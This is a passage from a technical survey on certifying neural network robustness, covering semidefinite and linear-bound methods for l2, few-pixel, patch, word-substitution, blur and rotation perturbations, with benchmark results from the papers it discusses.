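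The size of the matrix is the main obstacle. A digit classifier with 200 ReLUs and 784 pixels needs a matrix with nearly a million entries, and the worst-case running time of a general solver grows as the sixth power of the matrix's width. In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2022) therefore searched only among low-rank matrices, and in their experience a rank of 10 was enough. The smaller problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a poor solution. But the solver also returns multipliers, and any valid multipliers prove a lower bound, so a poor solution can loosen the certificate without making it false.

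They tested the method on Salman and colleagues' digit classifiers. The table shows how many of 1,000 images were certified for the classifier trained on PGD examples.

| Method | ℓ2 radius 1.0 | ℓ2 radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 45 (0.01 s) | 1 (0.01 s) |
| Optimal triangle relaxation | 209 (8 s) | 11 (11 s) |
| α,β-CROWN, limit 300 s | 672 (24 s) | 248 (138 s) |
| Low-rank semidefinite relaxation | 762 (47 s) | 411 (56 s) |
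| Upper limit from PGD | 774 | 471 |

At the smaller radius, the semidefinite method left 12 images undecided, compared with 565 for the triangle relaxation. At the larger radius, it certified more images than α,β-CROWN and took less than half as long on average.

Even the full relaxation is not always exact. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied a modified attack that must bring the network's output close to a chosen target. The relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under mild conditions, but usually loose for several.

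### Results on networks with small Lipschitz constants

Chiu and colleagues compared all these approaches on nine networks, using the first 200 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The table gives the verified accuracy on three of the networks, with the average time per image in brackets. For the two Lipschitz methods, the brackets instead give the total time to compute L, which the verifier does only once. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to β-CROWN, and both had a limit of 300 seconds per image.

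| Method | MNIST MLP, radius 1 | CIFAR-10 CNN-A, radius 24/255 | CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 994 | 9,326 | 65,546 |
| α-CROWN | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 7.5% (3.8 s) | 2.5% (47 s) |
| β-CROWN | 36% (302 s) | 20% (201 s) | 5% (289 s) |
| GCP-CROWN | 41% (173 s) | 20% (210 s) | 6% (286 s) |
| Product of layer norms | 29% (0.02 s) | 39% (0.2 s) | 47.5% (1.2 s) |
| LipSDP | 30.5% (62 s) | 39% (1.7 h) | too slow |
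| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 49% (12 s) | 63.5% (73 s) |
| Low-rank semidefinite relaxation | 53% (0.3 h) | too slow | too slow |
| Upper limit from PGD | 54% | 55.5% | 72.5% |

On ConvLarge, nearly five minutes of branch and bound per image added only 2.5 percentage points to α-CROWN's result. Multiplying the layers' norms took about a second in total and certified 47.5%. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5%, within 9 points of the PGD limit, and took about one and a half times as long as α-CROWN.

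The ranking is different on the small MNIST network, where SDP-CROWN's advantage is speed. The network has few enough neurons for branch and bound to split, and β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN both certify more images than SDP-CROWN. The semidefinite relaxation came within a point of the PGD limit but took about 18 minutes per image.

The training of these networks favoured some of the methods. Chiu and colleagues first trained each network in the ordinary way, then trained a new copy to reproduce the first one's outputs while keeping its spectral norms small. Other researchers build networks whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1 whatever the weights. Both approaches make the product of norms informative, as well as the balls that SDP-CROWN passes from layer to layer. LipSDP probably gained so little over the plain product because training had already reduced that product. The MNIST network classified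 only 79% of digits correctly.

### Networks trained without that constraint

A follow-up paper, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests five networks whose training did not limit the Lipschitz constant. It reports that the product of norms is between 325 and 1,132 for these networks, compared with between 0.8 and 5.1 for the nine earlier ones. The balls in the deeper layers of the five networks are far too large to be useful. The paper identifies two separate causes of looseness and addresses both.

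The first is the shape of the enclosure. The earlier method can use ellipsoids instead of balls, but their axes must line up with the neurons, and a weight matrix usually produces a tilted ellipsoid. The new method keeps the tilt by requiring that z = Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's set. Enforcing this exactly would require a large semidefinite constraint at every step, so the method uses a stricter condition that is easy to check, which compares a multiplier with weighted sums of the absolute entries in each row of a matrix. This works well for convolutional layers, where most entries are zero because each neuron interacts only with its neighbours.

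The other cause is that SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from α-CROWN, where they were chosen for a box. This matters when the ball is not centred at zero, as in the two-pixel network with its nominal input at (−1, 0). There the inherited slope is 0.15 for both neurons, and the best λ gives the same bound as before, 1.79, so the new offset does not improve it. With a slope of zero, the same formula gives 2.0, close to the true 2.09. The 2026 method optimises the slopes together with the offset.

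The table gives the verified accuracy at each network's test radius. Branch and bound had a limit of 150 seconds per image.

| Network | β-CROWN | Product of norms | SDP-CROWN | New method | New method with branch and bound | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 29.5% | 0% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.5% | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
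| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 24% | 0% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (CNN-A-Adv) | 12.5% | 0% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, small Lipschitz constant | 6% | 47.5% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 72.5% |

The product of norms certified nothing on the first four networks, so its strong results in the earlier experiment depended on how those networks were trained. SDP-CROWN also lost much of its lead, and on CNN-A-Adv it fell behind β-CROWN. There, SDP-CROWN took about 25 seconds per image and left a gap of 24 points to the PGD limit, which branch and bound reduced to 14.5 points. On networks like these, a failed ℓ2 certificate from the older fast methods is therefore weak evidence of a real vulnerability. SDP-CROWN currently handles only ReLU networks.

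On the small MNIST network, the slow methods no longer have such a clear advantage. With branch and bound, the new method certified 49.5% of images in 8 seconds per image, close to the upper limit of 50.5% set by the PGD attack. That limit is lower than the 53% that the earlier paper reports for the low-rank semidefinite relaxation at the same radius. If both figures concern the same network and images, one of them must be wrong, because a sound verifier cannot certify an image that an attack has broken. The newer paper does not include the semidefinite method in its comparison, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

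### Sharing an ℓ1 budget

The unit ℓ1 ball gives an exact result in the running example without any new technique. The largest absolute weight of x₁ + x₂ and of x₁ − x₂ is 1, so both neurons have the interval [−1, 1] and the upper line z/2 + 1/2. The linear bound is

m ≥ 2.5 − x₁ − 1 = 1.5 − x₁,

and its minimum over the diamond is 0.5. Even IBP gives 0.5 if it starts from these intervals, because each neuron outputs at most 1.

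This happens because the first layer's weights turn the diamond of pixel changes into the square [−1, 1]² of neuron inputs, so enclosing those inputs in a box adds no unreachable points. If the neurons received x₁ and x₂ directly, the margin would be 2.5 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), with a true minimum of 1.5 over the same diamond. The neurons would have the same intervals, but their inputs would fill only the diamond, and linear bounds would guarantee only 1.0.

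Chiu and colleagues (2026) extend their formula to ℓ1 and other ℓp balls but report experiments only for ℓ2. The offset formula is the same for every p from 1 to 2, so the offset for an ℓ1 ball is computed as if the ball were the larger ℓ2 ball of the same radius. Only the neurons' intervals and the final minimisation use the tighter ℓ1 limit. For the network with separate inputs, an offset computed over the unit disc gives a bound of 1.29, which removes a little over half of the looseness.

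## How can changes to a few pixels or a patch be bounded tightly?

An ℓ0 ball of radius t lets an adversary change up to t pixels to any valid values, so a verifier has to cover every choice of pixels.

### Why a box cannot enclose the set

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Boxes, ℓ2 balls and ℓ1 balls are convex, but ℓ0 balls are not. If only one pixel of the two-pixel network can change, the set contains the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), changes both pixels, so it lies outside the set.

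Most fast verifiers take a box as input. When the changed pixels can be anywhere in the image, every pixel reaches its lowest and highest valid values somewhere in the ball, so the smallest box containing the ball is the entire image space. Certifying that box would require the network to classify every possible image the same way. No useful network does this, so the enclosure gap alone rules out certification, however tightly the verifier bounds the network.

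In linear bound propagation, concretisation over an ℓ0 ball can be exact even though the ball isn't convex. This is because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of points in the set, so the function's value there is the same weighted average of its values at those points and can't be lower than all of them.

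### The shape of the convex hull

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, worked out exactly what this hull looks like. Suppose that pixel i has the nominal value xᵢ and can range from aᵢ to bᵢ. If it moves to yᵢ, let sᵢ be the size of the move as a fraction of the largest possible move in the same direction:

sᵢ = (yᵢ − xᵢ)/(bᵢ − xᵢ) for a move up, and sᵢ = (xᵢ − yᵢ)/(xᵢ − aᵢ) for a move down.

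On the range [−1, 1], a pixel that goes from 0.7 to 0.3 has moved 0.4 out of a possible 1.7, so its fraction is about 0.24. According to the theorem, the hull consists of the images whose pixels all stay within their ranges and satisfy

s₁ + … + sₙ ≤ t.

This inequality alone describes a polytope that resembles an ℓ1 ball but may stretch further in some directions than in others. The hull is the part of this polytope inside the box of valid images. For a colour image, sᵢ is the largest of the fractions for the pixel's three values.

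One half of the proof shows that every image in the convex hull meets both conditions. Images in the ℓ0 ball meet them because at most t of their fractions are non-zero and none exceeds 1. Both conditions define convex sets, so they also hold for every image in the hull.

The other half of the argument concerns the corners of the intersection. Suppose a corner had a pixel with a fraction strictly between 0 and 1. If the fractions add up to less than t, that fraction could rise or fall slightly and the point would stay in the set. If they add up to exactly t, which is a whole number, a second pixel must also have such a fraction, and either one could rise slightly while the other falls by the same amount. In both cases the point lies midway between two other points of the set, so it isn't a corner. Every fraction at a corner is therefore 0 or 1, and because the fractions add up to at most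 t, at most t pixels are changed, which puts the corner in the ℓ0 ball.

### Adding up the t most harmful changes

To minimise a linear function w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ over the ball, the verifier first computes the most harmful contribution that each pixel could make,

dᵢ = min(wᵢ(aᵢ − xᵢ), wᵢ(bᵢ − xᵢ)).

No dᵢ is positive and at most t pixels can contribute, so the minimum is the function's value at the nominal image plus the t lowest dᵢ. Two groups proposed this top-t rule in 2020 for greyscale images. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended it to arbitrary pixel ranges and to colour, where dᵢ is the sum of the worst contributions of the pixel's three values. Because dᵢ already uses each pixel's valid range, clipping doesn't loosen the result, although it can loosen the dual-norm formula for an ℓ2 ball.

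Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate the rule with a neuron that computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃. The nominal input is (−0.3, 0, 0.65), each value can range over [−1, 1], and two of the three can change. The neuron's nominal value is 3.95, and changing y₁, y₂ or y₃ alone can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55, respectively.

| Set | Change added to 3.95 for the lower bound | Lower bound | Upper bound |
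|---|---|---|---|
| Box | −1.4 − 3 − 11.55 | −12 | 12 |
| ℓ0 ball or its hull (top-t) | −3 − 11.55 | −10.6 | 9.55 |
| ℓ1-like polytope | 2 × (−11.55) | −19.15 | 9.95 |

This neuron belongs to a small network whose output should never be negative. Top-t proves this property because it gives a lower bound of 0.05 on the output. The box gives a lower bound of −1, so it can't prove the property, and neither can the polytope.

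### Why volume is a poor guide to tightness

The polytope fails even though it has almost the same volume as the hull in high dimensions. With 20 pixels and t = 2, the volume formulas give a polytope only 0.002% larger than the hull and a box about 2.3 trillion times as large as the hull.

But the polytope has long, thin spikes because it limits only the sum of the fractions. A single pixel can take up the whole sum and move t times as far as its range allows. In the example, the third value goes from 0.65 to −2.65, although its lowest valid value is −1. The spikes have hardly any volume, but a linear function takes its minimum at a corner, which may be the tip of a spike.

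Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen found the same pattern in experiments on real networks. They drew random sets of up to 200 pixels from images and let up to six pixels in each set change. Top-t never had a lower success rate than the box. With five or six changed pixels, even the box did better than the polytope. Tightness depends on how far an enclosure extends in the direction that lowers the margin, and volume is a poor measure of that.

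When only one pixel changes, the polytope has no spikes to cut off, because fractions that add up to at most 1 can't individually exceed 1. The hull is therefore the whole polytope. In the two-pixel network, the hull of the cross is the unit diamond, so top-1 gives the same linear bound as for the ℓ1 ball. The minimum of this bound is again 0.5, which is exact.

### Why top-t often fails on its own

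On practical networks, top-t can be far from exact even when only one pixel changes. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the first 100 images of each dataset with t = 1 and used a complete verifier to find the true number of robust images.

| Network | Correctly classified | Robust to any one-pixel change | Proved by top-t alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, trained on PGD examples | 99 | 97 | 94 |
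| MNIST, ConvSmall | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, trained on PGD examples | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, ConvMed, trained on PGD examples | 99 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvSmall, trained on PGD examples | 83 | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvMed, trained on PGD examples | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall, trained on PGD examples | 70 | 61 | 0 |

On the last four networks, top-t proved none of the images robust, although most of them were. The rule minimises every linear function exactly, so these failures come from the relaxation of the neurons.

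A simple network shows how large this loss can be. Suppose that n pixels start at 0, range over [−1, 1] and each feed a separate ReLU. If only one pixel can change, the outputs add up to at most 1. But each ReLU's input has the interval [−1, 1], which gives the upper line x/2 + 1/2, so linear bounds with top-1 allow a total of (n + 1)/2, or 392.5 for 784 pixels. The bound is loose because each line allows for its own pixel being the one that changes, and the sum includes all of these possibilities even though only one can occur.

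If the verifier instead treats each choice of pixel as a separate case, 783 of the neurons have constant inputs in each case and the bound is exactly 1. This is a form of branch and bound that splits on which pixels change instead of the usual signs of neurons.

### Covering many pixel sets at once

Checking each set of pixels separately becomes impractical as the sets get larger. A 784-pixel image of a digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, 16 billion sets of four and 2.4 trillion sets of five.

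Calzone, a verifier from 2023, proves robustness to changes in any t pixels by checking larger sets of pixels. If the classifier's answer stays the same however 30 particular pixels change, it also stays the same when any four of them change, so one proof covers 27,405 sets of four. The larger sets, called blocks, form a covering design, which means that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with seven points. The blocks 123, 146, 157, 247, 256, 345 and 367 contain all 21 pairs, so seven checks can replace 21.

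For each block, Calzone fixes the pixels outside it and passes the resulting box to a fast linear-bound verifier. This box is much smaller than the image space, so the proof may succeed. If it fails, Calzone covers the block with smaller blocks and verifies each of those. It passes blocks of t pixels to an exact mixed-integer solver, which makes the method complete.

Larger blocks require fewer checks, but those checks fail more often, and each block that fails must be split. Calzone therefore tests a sample of blocks of each size and uses the success rates and running times to plan which sizes to use.

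Covering designs with few blocks are hard to find for the number of pixels in a typical image. For digits, Calzone's coverings had on average 4 times as many blocks as a known theoretical minimum for t = 4, and 8.4 times as many for t = 5. Its successor, CoVerD, starts from projective geometry, which provides very small coverings but only for certain numbers of points. CoVerD takes a covering of a larger set, picks random points to stand for the image's pixels and deletes all other points from the blocks. The resulting blocks differ in size but still cover every set of t pixels. On average, there are 8% fewer blocks than the theoretical minimum for t = 4 and 15% fewer for t = 5, which is possible because that minimum applies only when block size has an upper limit.

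Shapira and colleagues describe one run in detail, for a fully connected digit classifier and t = 4. Among the coverings the planner compared, one had 137,561 blocks averaging 41 pixels, and the fast verifier succeeded on about 66% of blocks of that size. Another had 292,561 blocks averaging 34 pixels, with a success rate of 94% at that size. The planner chose the second, although it had twice as many blocks, because it was estimated to need far less splitting. The fast verifier ran 659,326 times in total, about once for every 24,000 sets of four pixels, and no block needed the exact solver. The analysis took 23 minutes on eight GPUs.

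On robust images, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for t = 4 and 5.1 times as fast for t = 5. It also proved some images robust to changes in any six pixels, a case not attempted with Calzone.

### Combining coverings with top-t

CoVerD's bounds are still looser than necessary inside each block. A block of 34 pixels covers sets of four, but the box lets all 34 change at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced this box with the ℓ0 ball inside the block, so that only t of its pixels can change together. Top-t computes the bounds in about the same time as the box formula, and the tighter bounds let CoVerD verify larger blocks, so it uses fewer of them.

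On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, using top-t made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. For one digit and t = 5, CoVerD reached its five-hour limit in all three runs, while the version with top-t finished in about 73 minutes each time. The top-t version was slower only on some images that both versions settled within minutes. Top-t can thus save hours when it bounds the pieces of a larger search, even though it proves nothing by itself on some networks.

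### Splitting on some of the changed pixels

CoVerD's blocks must contain all t changed pixels. FocusBranch, the 2026 verifier by Deng and colleagues, removes this requirement. Each of its subproblems has a focus set S and a level l, and allows at most t − l changed pixels outside S. When l = t, nothing outside S can change, which gives CoVerD's blocks with top-t. When l = 0, the subproblem is the whole ℓ0 ball.

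The levels in between can save a lot of work. Suppose t = 5, l = 1 and S contains a single pixel. The adversary can change this pixel and any four others, so one successful proof covers all 15.5 billion sets of five that include the pixel. If the attempt fails, FocusBranch raises the level to 2 and tries again with each possible second pixel added to S. When S has more than l pixels, FocusBranch instead splits S with a covering design.

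A small change to the top-t rule gives the minimum of a linear function over such a subproblem. The verifier adds the l most harmful contributions from S, then the t − l most harmful from all the remaining pixels. In an example by Deng and colleagues, four of eight pixels can change, S is {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2. The four most harmful pixels overall are 2, 4, 5 and 6, but they all lie outside S, where only two can change. The modified rule therefore picks 1 and 7 from S, then 2 and 4, which gives a tighter bound.

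FocusBranch first samples subproblems at every level, then starts at the level it estimates will be fastest. The table compares it with CoVerD at five changed pixels, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. The percentages are out of the images that the network classified correctly and that had no known successful attack on five or fewer pixels.

| Verifier | Six fully connected networks (421 images) | Five convolutional networks (319 images) |
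|---|---|---|
| CoVerD | 0.2% | 31.0% |
| CoVerD with top-t | 42.5% | 61.4% |
| FocusBranch | 87.2% | 85.9% |

These figures exclude the easiest failures, so they are not verified accuracies. FocusBranch certified 641 of all 1,100 test images, a verified accuracy of 58%. Because some images are misclassified or have known attacks, the true share of robust images is at most 67%, leaving only 9 percentage points uncertain.

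FocusBranch leads CoVerD for several reasons. It can process many subproblems together on a GPU. This batching probably accounts for much of the gain on convolutional networks, where the planner less often starts below the top level. The 30-minute limit also favours the faster tool, since CoVerD's own experiments allowed five hours. Five of the six fully connected networks were also trained against few-pixel changes. On the sixth, FocusBranch certified 69% of the images and CoVerD with top-t certified 13%.

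Both ways of splitting contribute. On one fully connected network, FocusBranch certified 61 of 70 eligible images with both, 56 with only covering designs, and 49 when it only added pixels one at a time.

The number of changed pixels remains the main obstacle. Across the networks that Deng and colleagues tested at each budget, FocusBranch certified 99.8% of eligible images at three pixels, 98.8% at four, 86.6% at five and 57% at six. On larger networks and colour images, the linear bounds are so loose that verification relies heavily on the exact solver even at three pixels. Deng and colleagues therefore tested their largest network, with about 35,000 neurons, and their CIFAR-10 network only at three pixels and on ten images each.

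### When the changed pixels are adjacent

A sticker on a road sign changes many pixels, but they all lie next to each other. This makes a patch much easier to cover than an ℓ0 ball that allows the same number of changes. A 5 × 5 patch has 576 possible positions in a 28 × 28 image, whereas there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 25 pixels from anywhere in the image.

For a single patch of known size, a verifier can check each position as a box. To minimise one linear function over all positions, it adds up the contributions dᵢ inside each possible patch and takes the lowest total. If four pixels in a row have contributions of −5, −1, −4 and −2, changing two neighbours can lower the function by at most 6, compared with 9 for any two pixels.

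The number of possible position combinations grows quickly with the number of patches. A 32 × 32 patch has 37,249 positions in a 224 × 224 image, and two such patches have about 700 million pairs of positions. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing positions by dividing the image into fixed, non-overlapping groups of adjacent pixels. The adversary can change at most k groups, and the change δ_g to each chosen group g can have Euclidean length up to ε.

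Their verifier uses the semidefinite relaxation of ReLUs. The choice of groups would add a yes-or-no variable for every group, so they replace it with one condition on the whole image,

‖δ₁‖₂ + ‖δ₂‖₂ + … ≤ kε.

Statisticians call a sum of this kind a group lasso. The condition resembles the ℓ1-like polytope, with groups in place of pixels. For k = 1, it describes the convex hull of the allowed changes, ignoring the limits on valid pixel values. For larger k, it has the same kind of spikes, because one group could change by the whole budget of kε. Also requiring every group to stay within ε would remove the spikes, but Nakagawa and colleagues test the two conditions only separately.

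One experiment compared methods that drop the yes-or-no variables with a reference version that keeps them, on digits shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels with k = 1 and ε = 0.1. The group lasso changed the optimal value by 0.34% on average, compared with 20.76% for a single ℓ2 limit on the whole image and 92.82% for letting every group change. The reference version already relaxes the ReLUs, so these figures measure only the enclosure gap. The group lasso also took less than 3% of the reference version's time. That comparison favors the group lasso, because with so few groups and k = 1 a verifier could instead solve one small continuous problem per group.

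The next table gives the share of 100 full-size digits that each method certified, with groups of four pixels and k = 1. The small network has two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the larger one has three hidden layers of 100. The last two methods let the whole image change within a norm ball.

| Method | Small, ordinary training, ε = 0.02 | Small, PGD training, ε = 0.1 | Larger, ordinary training, ε = 0.02 | Larger, PGD training, ε = 0.3 |
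|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group lasso | 86% | 91% | 69% | 69% |
| Single ℓ2 limit | 86% | 70% | 59% | 69% |
| Every group can change | 83% | 70% | 59% | 21% |
| Mixed-integer programming | 80% | 70% | 84% | 0% |
| CROWN | 79% | 47% | 84% | 4% |

On the small network with PGD training, the group lasso certified 91%, while the norm-ball methods certified at most 70%. Much of this difference probably comes from the perturbation sets, since the norm balls include far more changes than a patch can make.

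On the larger network with ordinary training, the norm-ball methods certified 84% of the images and the semidefinite method certified 69%. If the norm ball was the usual box of radius ε, it contains every change that the patch model allows, so at least 84% of the images are robust to the patch. In that case, the semidefinite method missed at least 15% of the images because of how it relaxes the neurons. A user who wants to certify as many images as possible could run both and accept a proof from either.

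Nakagawa and colleagues checked each image against only one rival class, so certifying the full prediction would give lower rates. The groups are also fixed. If they are 2 × 2 squares, a 2 × 2 sticker placed across their borders can touch four of them, and a certificate for k = 1 does not cover it. With k = 10, the group lasso certified 80% on the small PGD-trained network instead of 91%.

### Replacing words in a sentence

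An adversary who replaces up to t words of a sentence faces the same kind of limit. A text classifier usually turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen point out that if the classifier embeds each word independently, a word can be treated like a colour pixel, with its embedding in place of the three colour values. Top-t then adds up the t most harmful word changes.

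Their version draws a box around the embeddings of a word and its possible replacements, which adds an enclosure gap. Suppose a word has the embedding (0, 0) and its two replacements have (1, 0) and (0, 1). The box also contains (1, 1), which belongs to no word. For the function −y₁ − y₂, the box allows a contribution of −2, but the worst real replacement contributes only −1. A verifier that checks each replacement can use −1 and still apply top-t across the words.

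Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe three earlier methods that made different compromises. One applied IBP and let every word change, which removes the need to consider different combinations of changed words. Another limited the number of replacements but enclosed the hull in a simpler shape, because its developers thought the hull was too hard to handle. A third used dynamic programming to build up the worst case word by word.

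Deng and colleagues leave language models to future work. These models are large and highly non-linear, and most certificates for them rely on majority votes or random noise instead of direct bounds on the network.

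## Do rotations, blur and brightness changes allow tighter bounds?

A rotation or brightness change can alter every pixel, but a few parameters, such as the angle or the brightness shift, determine all the changes. The perturbation set therefore has only as many dimensions as there are parameters, however many pixels the image has. A verifier can keep these parameters in its calculation, so that opposite effects of different pixels cancel. It can also split a parameter's range into short intervals and compute a bound for each.

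### Keeping the parameter in the calculation

In the two-pixel network, a shared brightness change sets x₁ = x₂ = b, with b in [−1, 1]. The first neuron receives 2b and the second always receives 0. The first neuron's upper line is b + 1, so

m ≥ 2.5 − (b + 1) = 1.5 − b.

The minimum is 0.5, which is exact. If the verifier replaces the segment with the pixel box, linear bounds give −0.5.

The verifier has to use the brightness parameter b from the start of the calculation. If it uses the brightness condition only in the last step, it gets −0.5 again, as it did for the disc. Merging the brightness change with the network's first layer before running IBP also makes IBP exact, because the neurons then output at most 2 and 0. If the brightness change stays a separate layer, IBP turns the interval for b into a pixel box and gives −1.5.

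Linear bounds do well in this example, and the reason applies whenever a single parameter changes the input linearly. The input to every first-layer neuron is then a linear function of that parameter, so every neuron reaches the ends of its interval at the same two parameter values. The upper lines touch their ReLUs at those ends, so they are all exact at those two values. In a box or a disc, by contrast, different neurons reach their extremes at different inputs. The advantage fades in deeper layers, because the neurons' inputs no longer change linearly with the parameter.

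### Brightness, contrast and blur as linear layers

A contrast change multiplies every pixel by a number α. Because the nominal image is fixed, a combined contrast and brightness change, αxᵢ + β, is linear in α and β, so a layer with two inputs can produce it exactly. Clipping values to the valid range would add bends, which ReLUs can represent but the verifier must then relax. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) introduced Semantify-NN, which puts such layers in front of any network to cover changes of colour and lighting. *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio, 2025) addresses changes in an image's frequencies, where one number alters a wave pattern across the whole picture.

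Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, using weights from a small grid called a kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, let a strength z run from 0, where the kernel leaves the image alone, to 1, where it applies the full blur. For a diagonal camera shake across a 3 × 3 kernel, the centre has the weight 1 − 2z/3, two opposite corners have z/3 each, and the rest have 0. The result is linear in z because the image is constant:

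perturbed image = (1 − z) × original + z × fully blurred image.

Brückner and Lomuscio added this formula to the network as a layer with the single input z, then ran Venus on the result, a complete verifier that could split the range of z. The table gives the number of cases proved at full strength. The digit benchmark has three networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers, and ResNet18 has 11.7 million parameters.

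| Perturbation | Kernel | Digit networks, of 45 | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur (equal weights) | 3 × 3 | 44 | 32 |
| Box blur (equal weights) | 9 × 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Sharpening | 9 × 9 | 43 | 40 |
| Camera shake at 90° | 9 × 9 | 36 | 17 |
| Camera shake at 135° | 9 × 9 | 13 | 21 |

On these two benchmarks, Venus either proved robustness or found a counterexample for every query, without timing out at any kernel size or strength. The low verified counts for strong blur therefore reflect real weaknesses in the networks rather than loose bounds. This differs greatly from the ℓ∞ results on networks of this size.

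An earlier method encloses blurred images in a box. It finds the lowest and highest values in each pixel's neighbourhood and lets each pixel vary independently between these limits. When Brückner and Lomuscio ran it with the same verifier, Venus, on four benchmarks, it could not prove robustness in any case, even for 3 × 3 kernels. Venus nearly always found a counterexample in the box, but such an image may need a different kernel at every pixel, whereas a blur uses the same kernel across the image. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the box method, though, because a successful box proof would cover every kernel with weights between 0 and 1, while the one-parameter proof covers only one kind of blur.

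That narrowness matters in practice because a certificate for a nine-pixel shake does not cover a five-pixel shake. An image at z = 0.5 blends the sharp picture with the fully blurred one, which is different from the image a camera would produce if it moved half as far. Each kernel therefore needs a separate run.

If a parameter can take only a few values, no relaxation is needed. The 2017 paper *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* applies this to blur, where kernel sizes are whole numbers. A 28 × 28 image of a digit allows sizes from 2 to 28, so each type of blur gives at most 27 different images, and running the network on all of them gives an exact answer. Angles and blur strengths vary continuously, so their values can't all be tested this way.

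### Why a rotation is harder

To rotate an image, a program works out where each pixel of the new image lay in the old one. That point usually falls between four pixels, so bilinear interpolation averages the four, giving more weight to the closer ones. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), Balunović, Baader and colleagues give the example of one pixel in an image of a digit, using coordinates measured from the image's centre, where pixels have odd coordinates. After a 45-degree rotation, the pixel at (5, 1) takes its value from the point (2.83, 4.24), where the weighted average is about 0.30.

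Each averaging weight is the product of two distances that depend on the sine and cosine of the rotation angle. As the angle changes, the pixel's value therefore follows a curve, which may kink each time the point moves into a different group of four pixels. The rotated images form a curve in pixel space that a single linear layer cannot reproduce.

One could write the sines, products and absolute values as layers and let the verifier relax each of them. Balunović and colleagues found that this loses precision at every intermediate result. Their tool, DeepG, instead bounds the whole path from the angle to the pixel in one go:

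1. It samples some angles and finds the line that stays below the pixel's value at all of them, with the smallest average gap.
2. It bounds how far this line could rise above the true curve between the samples, using a limit on how fast the pixel's value can change.
3. It lowers the line by that amount, which makes it sound for every angle in the range.

For the pixel at (5, 1) and angles φ from 0 to π/4, five samples gave the line 1.07 − 0.90φ. The second step allowed for an overshoot of up to 0.10 by lowering the line to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which makes it a sound lower bound. DeepG finds an upper line in the same way and repeats the process for each pixel.

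### Boxes, lines and bent lines

An interval enclosure, like the one in the MetaRoom benchmark, is a pixel box and discards the angle. A linear enclosure, such as DeepG's, keeps the angle and confines each pixel to a band around the curve its value follows as the angle changes. Within the bands the pixels still vary independently, so the verifier must cover a small pixel box that shifts with the angle. This independence matters less as the bands get thinner.

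In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation and Lipschitz Optimisation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made the bands thinner by using piecewise linear edges instead of straight ones. The lower edge is the maximum of several lines, and the upper edge is the minimum of several others. They compared this enclosure, with two lines per edge, to a linear one on 50 MNIST images, without splitting the parameter range. Both used Venus with a 30-minute limit.

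| Network | Transformation | Verified, linear | Verified, piecewise linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | rotation, 10° | 20% | 48% |
| Convolutional | shearing, 0.2 | 18% | 50% |
| Convolutional | translation, 0.15 | 0% | 32% |
| Two layers | rotation, 5° | 26% | 28% |
| Two layers | shearing, 0.2 | 20% | 26% |
| Six layers | rotation, 15° | 0% | 2% |

On the two-layer network, Venus decided every image under both enclosures, so the enclosure gap can be measured cleanly. With the linear enclosure, it reported counterexamples for 80% of the sheared images. With the piecewise linear enclosure, it reported them for 74% and proved the rest robust. For three of the 50 images, therefore, the counterexample lay inside the linear enclosure but was not a sheared version of the digit. The same may be true of some of the remaining 74%, since the tighter enclosure also contains images that no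 shearing produces. Confirming a counterexample requires finding an actual shearing parameter that fools the network.

Piecewise linear bounds made of two lines work best when the curve of a pixel's value has one sharp corner. For scaling, their advantage over single straight lines peaked at a magnification of about 1.25 and then shrank, because the curves bend more times than two lines can follow. More lines would help, but the region they enclose would still be convex.

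### Splitting the parameter range

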